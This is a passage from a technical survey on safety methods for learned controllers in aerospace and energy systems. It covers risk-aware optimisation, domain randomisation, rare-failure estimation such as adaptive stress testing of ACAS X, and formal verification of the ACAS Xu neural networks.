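Operators often care more about staying within a limit than about the average result. A chance constraint requires the probability of exceeding the limit to be at most δ. If a power line has a limit of 180 megawatts and forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 megawatts, the operator can plan a flow of about 172 megawatts for δ = 5%, or about 165 for δ = 0.1%.

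If the operator knows only the mean and standard deviation of the errors, a distributionally robust constraint can protect against every distribution that matches them, but it requires a margin of √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations. The planned flow then drops to 158 megawatts for δ = 5%, which is still practical, and to 22 megawatts for δ = 0.1%, which leaves the line almost unusable.

A chance constraint treats an overload of 1 megawatt the same as one of 100. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account. It is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases:

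CVaR_α(L) = min_z { z + E[max(L − z, 0)]/α }

Suppose the power plant's true trip probability is 1 in 10,000. The average loss from trips at full output is then 2 per step, the same as the income lost by reducing output. But in the worst 1% of steps, full output loses 200 on average, because one in 100 of those steps is a trip. An operator who minimises CVaR at this level would choose reduced output.

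CVaR also equals the worst average loss an adversary could cause by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α. Here, the adversary could raise the trip probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. But if the estimated probability is zero, multiplying it has no effect. CVaR therefore makes a policy averse to known risks but doesn't correct for ignorance of the probabilities.

Many designers add a penalty for unsafe events to the reward. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that optimisation may then lead to more of these events if that improves other parts of the reward. The designers of ACAS X deliberately made this kind of trade-off between near mid-air collisions and alerts, but the tuning took 15 months.

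Model predictive control (MPC) can build in similar safety margins. Robust MPC assumes that disturbances have a known maximum size, and plans within tighter limits so that the real system stays within the original ones. Suppose a reactor's power must stay below 100%, disturbances change it by up to 0.5 percentage points per step, and a feedback loop removes half of any deviation at each step. The deviation cannot exceed 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 point, so the controller can plan for up to 99%. Without the feedback loop, the deviation could reach 10 points over a 20-step horizon, and the controller could plan for only up to 90%.

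Stochastic MPC uses chance constraints instead. If the reactor's disturbances are independent and roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a 5% risk of exceeding the limit at each step allows a planned power of 99.6%. The extra 0.6 points depend on the disturbances being independent. A fault that raises power by 0.5 points at every step would break this assumption, but the robust margin would still cover it.

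Predictive controllers can also be too slow. Those that sample many possible futures often need hundreds or thousands of model runs at each step, which takes too long with an accurate plasma model, so Sonker and colleagues trained a policy for DIII-D in advance. Earlier work used MPC to control plasma rotation only in simulation.

### Training in many simulators

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's physical parameters, such as mass, drag and delays, from one training run to the next. The policy maximises its average reward over these variations:

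max_π E_{ξ ~ p(ξ)}[ J(π, ξ) ]

where ξ is a set of parameters and J(π, ξ) is the policy's value in the simulator with those parameters. Because this is an average, a policy can still do very badly in a rare combination of parameters.

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) used a small racing drone to measure the benefits and drawbacks of randomizing model parameters during training. They estimated the drone's parameters from manual flights, then trained controllers with different amounts of random variation around those estimates. They also trained a general controller with ranges wide enough to include a larger drone. Each controller made three 12-second flights around a seven-gate course, and the team repeated the flights in simulation.

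| Variation in training | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in real flight | Average speed in real flight (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5–7 | 6.5–6.6 |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 7.1 |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 6.5–6.6 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 6.3–6.4 |
| General controller | 42 | 31 | 6.3–6.4 |

The controller without randomisation earned the highest reward in simulation and the lowest in real flight, a reversal typical of model exploitation. Varying the parameters by 10% was enough to prevent this. Raising the variation to 30% reduced the average speed by about a tenth. The general controller passed fewer gates than the specialised ones with randomisation, but it could also fly the larger drone. In simulation, the specialised controllers crashed almost every time on the other drone, even with 30% variation, because the two drones' parameter ranges did not overlap.

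*GzDRL* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a simulated quadrotor balancing an inverted pendulum. When the dynamics varied, a policy trained with 10% variation averaged 643, compared with 440 for one trained without it. The policy trained with variation scored lower during training (398 compared with 428), although harder training conditions may explain part of that gap.

Other drone researchers have settled on similar ranges. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) recommends varying mass, inertia, the motor model and thrust by 10–20%, and found that too much variation made control significantly worse. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied mass by 5%, thrust, drag and inertia by 10%, and delays by up to 40 milliseconds. Its policies then flew real drones without further training.

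These ranges suit drones whose parameters engineers have already measured fairly well. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) stresses that the real system may lie outside the chosen ranges. For precise tasks, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomising only what remains uncertain.

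### Error bands from past errors

Conformal prediction adds an error band to any model's predictions without assuming that the model is correct. The engineer sorts the sizes of the model's errors on n cases it did not train on, from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A band extending that far on either side of the next prediction contains the true value with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 99 past errors in a wind forecast, the 95th smallest gives a 95% band. A planner can treat the edges of the band as the worst case.

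The guarantee requires exchangeable data, which means that every ordering of the past cases and the new one is equally likely. Decision-making tends to break this condition because a new policy takes the system to states that the old one avoided, so the model's errors come from a different distribution. Seasons, wear and upgrades also change the distribution. The records at DIII-D, for example, cover more than a decade of changes to the machine.

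Even for exchangeable data, the guarantee is an average over all cases. If storms make up 5% of days, a 95% band for wind power could be right on every calm day and wrong on every stormy one. Strict targets also need a lot of data. A 99.9% band requires at least 999 past errors, and a band that fails once in a billion cases requires about a billion.

### How much caution is enough

The most common objection to these methods is that they sacrifice performance to prevent events that may never happen. If the power plant cannot trip, reducing output wastes 2 per step. Running at reduced output also produces no new evidence about full output, so the operator never discovers the mistake. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) concludes that the caution produced by randomised training is worthwhile if the real system is unknown and failure is expensive, and wasteful otherwise.

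A limited trial is sometimes a better response to uncertainty. Another 20,000 steps at full output without a trip would lower the 95% upper bound on the trip probability to the break-even point of 1 in 10,000. If trips never happen, this trial earns an extra 40,000. If the true probability is 3 in 10,000 and the operator returns to reduced output after the first trip, the expected loss is about 13,000. This approach works because the plant can recover from a trip. It would be unacceptable for a collision avoidance system, where the trial could end in a collision.

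Critics also point out that the size of an uncertainty set can be arbitrary. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% lowers the worst-case value of full output from 94 to 91, and no physical law determines which level to use. Sonker and colleagues increased the artificial sensor noise for the DIII-D policy until its performance in the learned model began to suffer. This measures how much noise the policy can tolerate, which may have little to do with how inaccurate the sensors are.

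One reply is to calculate where the decision changes. For the power plant, reduced output has the better worst case at any confidence level above 63%, so 95% and 99% lead to the same decision. In the drone experiment, any variation from 10% to 30% avoided the failure, and the choice within that range mainly affected speed. If the decision changes within the range experts consider reasonable, the operator needs more data or a design that makes failure less severe.

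### Hazards missing from the model

None of these methods covers an outcome the model cannot represent, which is the hardest objection to answer. A robust MDP, for example, varies the probabilities of moving between a fixed set of states. If the states for a power plant do not include a cracked pipe, changing the probabilities will not account for one. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that better calibration likewise cannot recover a hazard that a learned model does not represent.

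Ma and colleagues' main example is a driverless car turning across oncoming traffic. The road will most likely be clear, but a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked vehicle. A model trained to predict what usually happens, or to produce realistic images, may discard the details that reveal this danger, and a later risk calculation cannot restore them. Ma and colleagues propose training models to predict risk and the chance of recovery as well as the next state, and to keep unlikely futures that would change the decision. They also want the model to indicate when the evidence is too weak to support an action. The proposal is a research direction without experimental results.

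*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* argues that image analysis alone is unlikely to produce reliable models of how objects move and interact, and that world models trained on video will still need structured knowledge of the physical world.

*GURU* (2026) describes a design for spacecraft and reactors in which a learned world model predicts the next state, and a validated physics calculation or a measurement corrects the prediction before the system acts on it. The system also checks plans against symbolic rules, and it can detect unfamiliar inputs and block actions based on them.

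Checks on the model need to be independent of it. Wang and colleagues warn that if one model both predicts outcomes and scores actions, the predictions and scores can fail together because they share data and internal representations. Refusing to act is safe only if the system has a safe state to wait in. A reactor can usually shut down, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a humanoid robot carrying a load over slippery ground may have to adjust its footing before it can safely wait.

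## Finding rare failures and estimating how often they happen

A controller that performs well on average may still fail in a situation that comes up once in a million runs. Engineers search for such failures in simulation, and must separately estimate how often they will occur in service. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, illustrate the difference with a terrain warning system for pilots. A test might find a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain for which the warning sounds too late. This establishes the fault, but a certification authority also needs to know how often the fleet will meet those conditions.

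Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, divide the first task into finding any failure (falsification) and finding the most likely one. A good method for estimating the total probability of failure has to sample the failures, so it also does both of these. But some of the best methods for finding failures don't estimate how often they occur.

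### Building encounters from radar tracks

To test a collision avoidance system, engineers generate traffic from an encounter model, a probabilistic description of how aircraft behave near each other. According to Katz and colleagues, engineers built the current US models by picking out encounters from nine months of radar tracks and fitting a probability distribution to variables such as altitude and speed.

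The distribution is a Bayesian network, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the values of certain others. Suppose 60% of aircraft are low and 40% are high, and that 10% of the low ones and 80% of the high ones are fast. Then 6% of all aircraft are both low and fast. A simulator that drew altitude and speed independently would make 23% of them low and fast, almost four times the correct share.

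An encounter model usually consists of two networks. The simulator draws the aircraft's starting states from the first. The second gives the probabilities of the next values given the current ones, and the simulator draws from it at every time step to produce the flight paths. If air traffic control is in contact with the aircraft, their movements are related, so the model has to generate both paths together. The simulator can draw the two paths independently and combine them for aircraft flying by visual rules without that contact. Engineers have built separate models for small drones, air ambulances, gliders and balloons, and they rely on expert judgement for aircraft too new to have enough data.

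Every probability estimated from these simulations depends on the encounters used as input. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces FAA results for TCAS and a development version of ACAS Xa on three sets of simulated encounters.

| Encounter set | Number of encounters | NMACs per 10,000 with TCAS | NMACs per 10,000 with ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
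| LLCEM | 6.0 million | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

The risk with ACAS Xa is over 100 times higher in the last set than in the first, although the system is the same. Its advantage over TCAS also varies by a factor of three. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) warns that encounters designed to trigger collision avoidance may not suit a test of whether a system keeps aircraft well clear of each other. The risk figures are probabilities per encounter, so an analyst who wants a rate per flight hour has to multiply them by the frequency of encounters, which is another estimate.

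### The cost of plain simulation

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability p is to run N random simulations and divide the number of failures by N. Engineers call this Monte Carlo simulation. The standard deviation of the result is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is

relative error ≈ 1/√(Np)

If each simulation run fails with probability p, N runs produce Np failures on average. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes 100 million runs if p is one in a million. A simulator that completes 1,000 runs a second would take 28 hours. A detailed plant model that takes a minute per run would take 190 years on one processor.

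If every encounter counts equally, this formula gives a statistical error in the ACAS Xa figures above of about 3% for the first set and 0.6% for the second. The ACAS Xa figures themselves differ by a factor of two, and further runs would make each more precise without reducing that difference.

### Sampling dangerous cases on purpose

In an invented example, gusts follow a normal distribution and an aircraft fails a test if a gust exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which happens about once in a million runs. Importance sampling draws the gusts from another distribution q, the proposal, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original distribution and f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise,

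P(failure) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The weight of each run is the likelihood ratio, p/q. If the engineer centres the proposal on 4.75 standard deviations, about half of the runs fail. A gust of that size is about 80,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the original distribution, so a failure there counts as 1/80,000 of a failure. Reaching a relative error of 10% now takes about 540 runs instead of 100 million.

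The best proposal distribution would generate only failures, in the proportions in which they really occur. All the samples would then have equal weights, and a single run would give the exact failure probability. But constructing this distribution requires already knowing that probability, so engineers approximate the distribution instead.

The cross-entropy method does this in rounds. It simulates a batch from the current proposal and keeps the tenth of the runs that came closest to failure. It then fits a new proposal to those runs, weighting each by its likelihood ratio. In the gust example, with large batches and a fixed spread, the centre of the proposal moves from 0 to about 1.8, then 3.3, then 4.8 standard deviations over three rounds. The method then estimates the failure probability from a final batch drawn from the last proposal.

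The engineer has to choose a family of distributions for the proposal. A single normal distribution suits the gust example, where all failures lie on one side. It works poorly if failures occur in several separate regions, because it can end up covering only one of them or spread across the safe space between them.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Subset simulation doesn't need a proposal. It divides the path to failure into nested events and multiplies their conditional probabilities:

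P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F₆ | F₅)

Six levels with a probability of 0.1 each give one in a million. In the gust example, the levels are gusts above 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75 standard deviations. The algorithm finds such levels as it goes:

1. Run 5,400 simulations with ordinary disturbances and rank them by how close they came to failure.
2. Set a threshold that the closest 540 pass. The estimated probability of passing it is 0.1.
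3. Make small random changes to the disturbances in those 540 runs and simulate again. Reject any change that falls back below the threshold, and accept the others at a rate that preserves the disturbances' natural proportions. Continue until there are 5,400 runs beyond the threshold.
4. Set a stricter threshold in the same way, and repeat until at least a tenth of the runs are failures.

The figure of 5,400 runs per level comes from the error formula. At a level with probability 0.1, N independent runs give a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N. The squared errors of six levels add up to 54/N, and setting this equal to 0.1² gives N = 5,400. The six levels together need about 32,000 runs, some 3,000 times fewer than plain simulation.

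However, the runs at later levels are not independent. Each starts as a slight modification of an earlier one, and whenever the algorithm rejects a change it counts the old run again, so these runs contain less information than the same number of independent ones. If correlation triples the variance at every level after the first, each level needs 14,400 runs and the total rises to about 86,000. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical budget of 20,000 runs per level, or about 100,000 in all, for a probability of one in 100,000. Plain simulation would need 10 million runs to estimate the same probability.

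The method also depends on a score that measures closeness to failure. For two aircraft, the smallest distance between them is an obvious choice, and *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (2016) applies the method to conflicts between aircraft. An image classifier has no obvious score, so Wang and colleagues learn one from examples of normal and failed cases. On a test with handwritten digits, where plain simulation could provide the correct answer for comparison, their average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of conventional subset simulation with a tuned score.

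### Training an adversary

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning (RL) to search for failures. The learner controls the disturbances, such as gusts or the manoeuvres of other pilots, while the system under test behaves as usual. At each step the learner receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. If the run ends without a failure, it also receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, which guides it towards failures. The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole path, so maximising the total reward means finding the most likely path that ends in failure.

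For example, ten disturbances with a probability of 0.5 each have a total log probability of −6.9. Nine with a probability of 0.9 each and one with a probability of one in a million have a total of −14.8. If both sequences cause a failure, the learner receives a higher reward for the first, which doesn't include an extremely unlikely disturbance.

Lee and colleagues applied AST to prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was developing the system. They had only a compiled program whose internal state they could not read or set, so their learner chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. Each seed fixed the disturbances for one step, and the learner could return to any earlier situation by replaying the seeds that led to it. A tree search tried many continuations and spent more time on the promising ones. Given the same computing time on a laptop, plain simulation found no near mid-air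 collisions (NMACs), while the tree search found more the longer it ran.

The search found an NMAC in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. These results show how the system can fail, not how often it does, because the encounters started in configurations likely to lead to an NMAC and the learner then searched for ways to cause one. In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude between the system's advisory and the pilot's response, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the messages that coordinate each pair could conflict, and all three crews then received the same vertical instruction and gained no separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

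Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel and rewarded the learner for finding encounters in which only one of them failed. They searched 27,000 paths for each kind of failure and found 28 in which an NMAC occurred only with ACAS X and 39 in which one occurred only with TCAS. Some of the 28 ACAS X failures involved aircraft climbing or descending very fast. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS to avoid nuisance alerts, and in these cases the delay left too little time.

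Moss, Lee and colleagues (*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, 2020) tested a component that converts a list of waypoints into a flight path. They counted a failure when the length of a turn in the output disagreed with the length implied by its radius and angle. In 5,000 runs per method, adaptive stress testing found 4,394 failures, the cross-entropy method found 24, and plain simulation found 5. The cross-entropy method had got stuck on a poor proposal distribution.

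The 4,394 failures come from a smaller number of distinct faults, because once AST finds a failure it looks for more likely versions of it. Many were caused by two waypoints in almost the same place. In one case, the waypoints were 486 feet apart and the turn ran about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. Moss and colleagues also sampled 5,000 routes from a navigation database and found no failures, so the fault appears to need an unusual flight plan. By the zero-failure bound, the failure rate on such routes could still be as high as 6 in 10,000.

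### Learning where the failures are

Many tests return only pass or fail, not a score that a search could use to rank inputs. The Bayesian safety validation method of Moss and colleagues handles this by fitting a Gaussian process to the results so far and using it to predict the probability of failure for every input. In each round, the algorithm runs three new tests: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between passing and failing, and one inside the predicted failure region. It favors conditions likely in service when choosing the first two, especially in early rounds, and draws the third directly from those conditions. At the end, it estimates the overall probability of failure by adding up the operational probability of all inputs where the Gaussian process predicts failure, which needs no further simulation.

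On one test problem, plain simulation produced no estimate within about 250,000 runs, while the new method used fewer than 1,000. Moss and colleagues also applied the method to a neural network that finds runways in camera images, and in 2023 they were using it to supplement the FAA certification of learned components in an autonomous cargo aircraft. The runway study varied two inputs, the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. Such a search is efficient partly because it covers few inputs, so it can't estimate the effect of rain or low sun unless the engineer adds them.

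Diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, can handle far more inputs. They learn to turn random noise into realistic samples, which here are sequences of disturbances that cause failures. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model adaptively, based on how close each run came to failure. On five problems with up to 1,200 dimensions, the model's samples matched the true distribution of failures better than samples from the comparison methods did.

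*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used a diffusion model to generate sensor errors that make a driverless car crash, and up to 21% of its samples led to a collision. In one traffic scenario, the cross-entropy method caused collisions more often than the diffusion model. But it produced too few of the failures at the two edges of the true distribution and too many of a rare kind in the middle, so a high failure rate doesn't show that a sampler covers the possible failures well. Even with a realistic set of failures, an engineer still needs weights or a separate count to estimate their total probability.

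### A small error can hide a missed failure

Suppose the aircraft in the gust example also fails if a gust from the opposite direction exceeds 4.5 standard deviations. Such a gust occurs 3.4 times in a million, so the true failure probability is 4.4 in a million. The proposal centred on 4.75 in the first direction would produce one about once in 10²⁰ runs. After 540 runs, the engineer has seen only the first kind of failure and reports a failure probability of one in a million, with an error of 10%.

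The estimator is unbiased in theory, because the missing gust would carry an enormous weight if it were sampled. But the engineer calculates the error from the weights in the sample, so the calculated error doesn't account for a failure that was never sampled.

A common precaution is a defensive mixture, which draws a fraction α of the runs from the chosen proposal and the rest from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α). Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this limit to derive an upper bound on the failure probability that holds for a finite number of runs:

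Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Here Z̄ is the weighted estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results and β is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. In a test with a car's adaptive cruise control, the gap between the bound and the true probability shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for plain simulation, so ten times as many runs reduced it about tenfold instead of threefold. The gain was smaller for a simulated quadrotor, partly because the learned failure region left out some failures. After a million runs, the bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain simulation and a true value of about 1.37%.

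Both systems failed around 1% of the time. For much rarer failures, the last term of the bound dominates. At 95% confidence, that term is about 8.6W/N. In the gust example, with half the runs from each distribution, it is about 3%, or 30,000 times the estimate. A bound of one in a billion would take more than 8.6 billion runs, compared with 3 billion failure-free runs of plain simulation. So many runs are necessary because a failure region that the proposal doesn't cover can appear only in runs from the original distribution, so the other runs can't rule it out.

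Another 2026 guarantee, from Wang and colleagues, limits only how far the estimate can overstate the risk. They assume that the ratio of the estimate to the true probability does not grow, on average, from one level of subset simulation to the next. A standard inequality then gives a 95% chance that the estimate never exceeds 20 times the true probability, even if the engineer stops early. The guarantee does not cover underestimates, which are more dangerous in safety work.

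Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, avoids the billions of runs that sampling alone would need by combining sampling with proof. It divides a program's possible inputs into regions and tries to prove that the outcome is the same throughout each one. It samples only from the regions where it cannot prove this. If those regions have a total probability of w, showing that the failure probability is at most τ takes about 3w/τ failure-free runs. For τ = 10⁻⁹, that is 3 million runs if w is one in a thousand and 3,000 if w is one in a million.

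In experiments, DiSE needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling when failures were rare and concentrated in a few regions. It was no better overall on 126 standard test programs. It gave exact answers for 59, but plain sampling gave the narrower range for 62 and had the smaller median error. The tool handles only integer arithmetic and inputs that vary independently, so it cannot use a Bayesian network as an encounter model.

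### Reactor accidents and blackouts

Nuclear engineers have estimated how often rare accidents happen since the 1970s, mostly without random simulation. They calculate core damage frequency in a probabilistic risk assessment. An event tree branches according to whether each safety system works after an initial fault, and fault trees trace each system's failure to pump faults, valve faults and human errors. Software lists the smallest combinations of failures that would damage the core and adds up their probabilities.

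The probability of a rare failure can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the events that lead to it. As in subset simulation, each factor is large enough to estimate, even when the product is tiny. The product is correct only if each probability takes into account what has already failed. Suppose two backup pumps each fail once in 100 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 demands. But if 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, the probability that both fail is 0.0005 + 0.0095², or about 6 in 10,000. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled almost all of the site's emergency diesel generators.

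A fault tree usually treats a component as either working or failed. A learned controller may choose a dangerous action while every component works, so the analyst needs a probability for that action in each accident sequence. One way to estimate it is dynamic risk assessment, which connects the event tree to a simulation of the plant, but simulating rare events again requires a lot of computation.

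Cascading blackouts are harder to represent as a tree because the outcome depends on which line trips next and when. A grid with 10,000 elements has about 167 billion possible triple outages, and checking each for one millisecond would take more than five years. Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein searched for the harmful ones in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry* (2015). Their algorithm starts from a large random set of outages that causes a blackout. It then tries smaller random subsets and keeps those that still cause a blackout, until every remaining outage is necessary to cause it. On a small test grid and a model of the Polish grid, they combined these sets with the probability of each outage to estimate the risk at least 100 times faster than plain simulation.

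Finding failures is the first step in estimating their probability, but the estimate also depends on the outage probabilities. A storm can take out several power lines in the same area, and a tsunami can flood several generators. If the estimate treats those outages as independent, it will be wrong, and a faster search won't correct it. Subset simulation, which uses a score to track progress toward failure, is difficult to apply to cascades because customers may lose no power until late in the sequence. Lost load is therefore a poor early score, and the highest loading on any line may be a better one.

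### Checking the estimate and the simulator

Engineers can test an estimator on an easier version of the problem. Before estimating how often aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically, they can apply the same method to a separation of 500 feet, where plain simulation produces enough cases for comparison. If the two estimates agree, engineers can have more confidence in the method, although a new kind of failure may still appear only at smaller separations. They can also repeat a search from different starting points and with different methods. If each search keeps finding new types of failure, the list is incomplete. Katz and colleagues describe an older practice in which experts create difficult encounters by varying vertical speeds, accelerations and miss distances by hand.

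None of this reveals an error in the simulator. If the true spread of gusts in the original one-sided example is 10% larger than in the model, the failure probability is about 7.8 in a million instead of 1 in a million. An estimator with only a 10% error on the simulator's failure probability would still be wrong about the true probability by a factor of almost eight. Ray and Thakkar likewise state that their guarantee holds only if the distribution of inputs is right.

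A search can also find only failures that the simulator can produce. In Lee and colleagues' tests of ACAS X, the sensors had no noise and every pilot followed every advisory after a fixed delay. AST therefore could not find failures in which a crew obeyed a controller instead, as at Überlingen, or ignored the advisory.

In practice, an engineer can calculate the failure probability for several plausible input distributions and report the range. With importance sampling, this can take little extra computation, because changing the input distribution p changes only the weights and the engineer can reuse the simulations. But the original proposal distribution must still cover the failures that matter under the new p.

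Flight tests provide real data for checking simulations. The ACAS Xa development team flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct and validate its simulation tools. The aircraft had to stay safely apart, so the flights could test the models of sensors, motion and pilots but not the rate of near mid-air collisions (NMACs). A nine-month evaluation in normal operations then led to changes in the traffic alerts and tracking algorithms.

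After deployment, regulators and researchers continue monitoring by collecting the details that TCAS and ACAS X broadcast with every resolution advisory. Advisories are far more common than NMACs, so they can use these records to detect that a simulator has the wrong mix of encounters long before there are enough NMACs to compare.

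## What can be proved about a learned controller

However many encounters engineers simulate, some inputs remain untested, but a proof can cover every input in a stated range. Much of the work on proving properties of neural networks began with one aircraft system, in which the networks were meant to replace a lookup table.

### Compressing the ACAS Xu table

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, looked up its turn advice in a precomputed table of over 2 gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for certified avionics, so developers trained neural networks to reproduce the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a coarse value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together the networks took up less than 3 megabytes.

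Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

A network only approximates the table's scores, which can change the advice. Suppose the table gives 10.0 for a weak left turn and 10.2 for a strong one. If the network's scores are 10.15 and 10.05, each is off by only 0.15, but the advice has switched. Errors like this shift the boundaries between advisories and can leave a small patch of wrong advice inside a region where the advice is otherwise right. However, the table stores values only at discrete points, and a network can sometimes do better between them.

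A reviewer cannot check a network entry by entry, as they could a table. Testing it at 100 values of each input would take 10 billion evaluations and still leave gaps between the tested points. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues considered this insufficient to rule out faults in a continuous network.

### How a verifier works

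A verifier takes a network and a property, which consists of a constraint on the inputs and a constraint on the outputs. For example, a property might state that if the intruder is directly ahead and within a certain distance, the advice is never "clear of conflict". The verifier searches for an input that satisfies the first constraint and violates the second. Any such input is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. If the verifier establishes that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

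The weighted sums inside a network are easy to analyse, but the rectified linear units (ReLUs) make verification difficult. A ReLU passes on a positive value unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. If each unit is fixed as active (passing its value on) or inactive (outputting zero), the whole network becomes linear. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

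A network with two units is small enough to verify by hand. Let the input x lie between 0 and 2, and let

u = max(0, 2x − 1), v = max(0, 1 − x), y = u + 2v

The property is that the output y never exceeds 3.5.

Bound propagation uses the range of the input to bound each later value in the network. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 3, u lies between 0 and 3. Since 1 − x lies between −1 and 1, v lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, which doesn't settle the question. This bound is loose because u and v reach their maximums at different inputs, x = 2 for u and x = 0 for v.

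The verifier can tighten it by splitting into cases:

- If u is inactive, x is at most 0.5. Then v must be active, and y = 2(1 − x), which is at most 2.
- If u is active and v is active, x lies between 0.5 and 1, and y = (2x − 1) + 2(1 − x) = 1.
- If u is active and v is inactive, x is at least 1, and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 3.

The output stays below 3.5 in every case, so the property holds. The verifier needed three cases instead of four because the bounds on x ruled out the combination with both units inactive. With a limit of 2.5, the third case would have produced the counterexample x = 2, which gives y = 3.

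Linear bounds can also prove this property without splitting. Over these ranges, u ≤ 1.5x and v ≤ 1 − 0.5x, so y ≤ 1.5x + 2(1 − 0.5x) = 2 + 0.5x, which is at most 3. Unlike the simple ranges, these bounds reflect that u and v depend on the same x. The fastest current tools compute such bounds on graphics processors and split only when the bounds are too loose.

### From days to seconds

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle networks with perhaps 10 or 20 hidden units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It stores the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables, lets them violate the ReLU function temporarily, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. In practice, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

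Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on dozens of networks. They settled 166 of 171 queries in about ten days of computing time, and the other five timed out. They proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, under stated conditions. Each of these proofs took about five minutes. Proving a property about distant, slower intruders on 41 networks took 110 hours in total. One network violated a property about consistent advice. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was weak left, it could give advice other than weak left or "clear of conflict".

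The same networks are now an easy test for verification tools. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 queries in an expanded version of the set within the limit of 116 seconds per query. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled many of them in about two seconds each. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

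The table below gives the winner's results on the competition problems closest to aerospace and energy.

| Network | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advice | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
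| Safety certificates for control tasks | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Power-flow optimisation | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. It proved all 18 properties of the largest network, which had 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But those properties concern small changes to the pixels of particular images, which leave few units whose state is in doubt. Some much smaller image classifiers were harder to verify. In a separate run with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 14% of the queries on one of them, even though that classifier had been trained to be easy to verify.

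### From one decision to a whole flight

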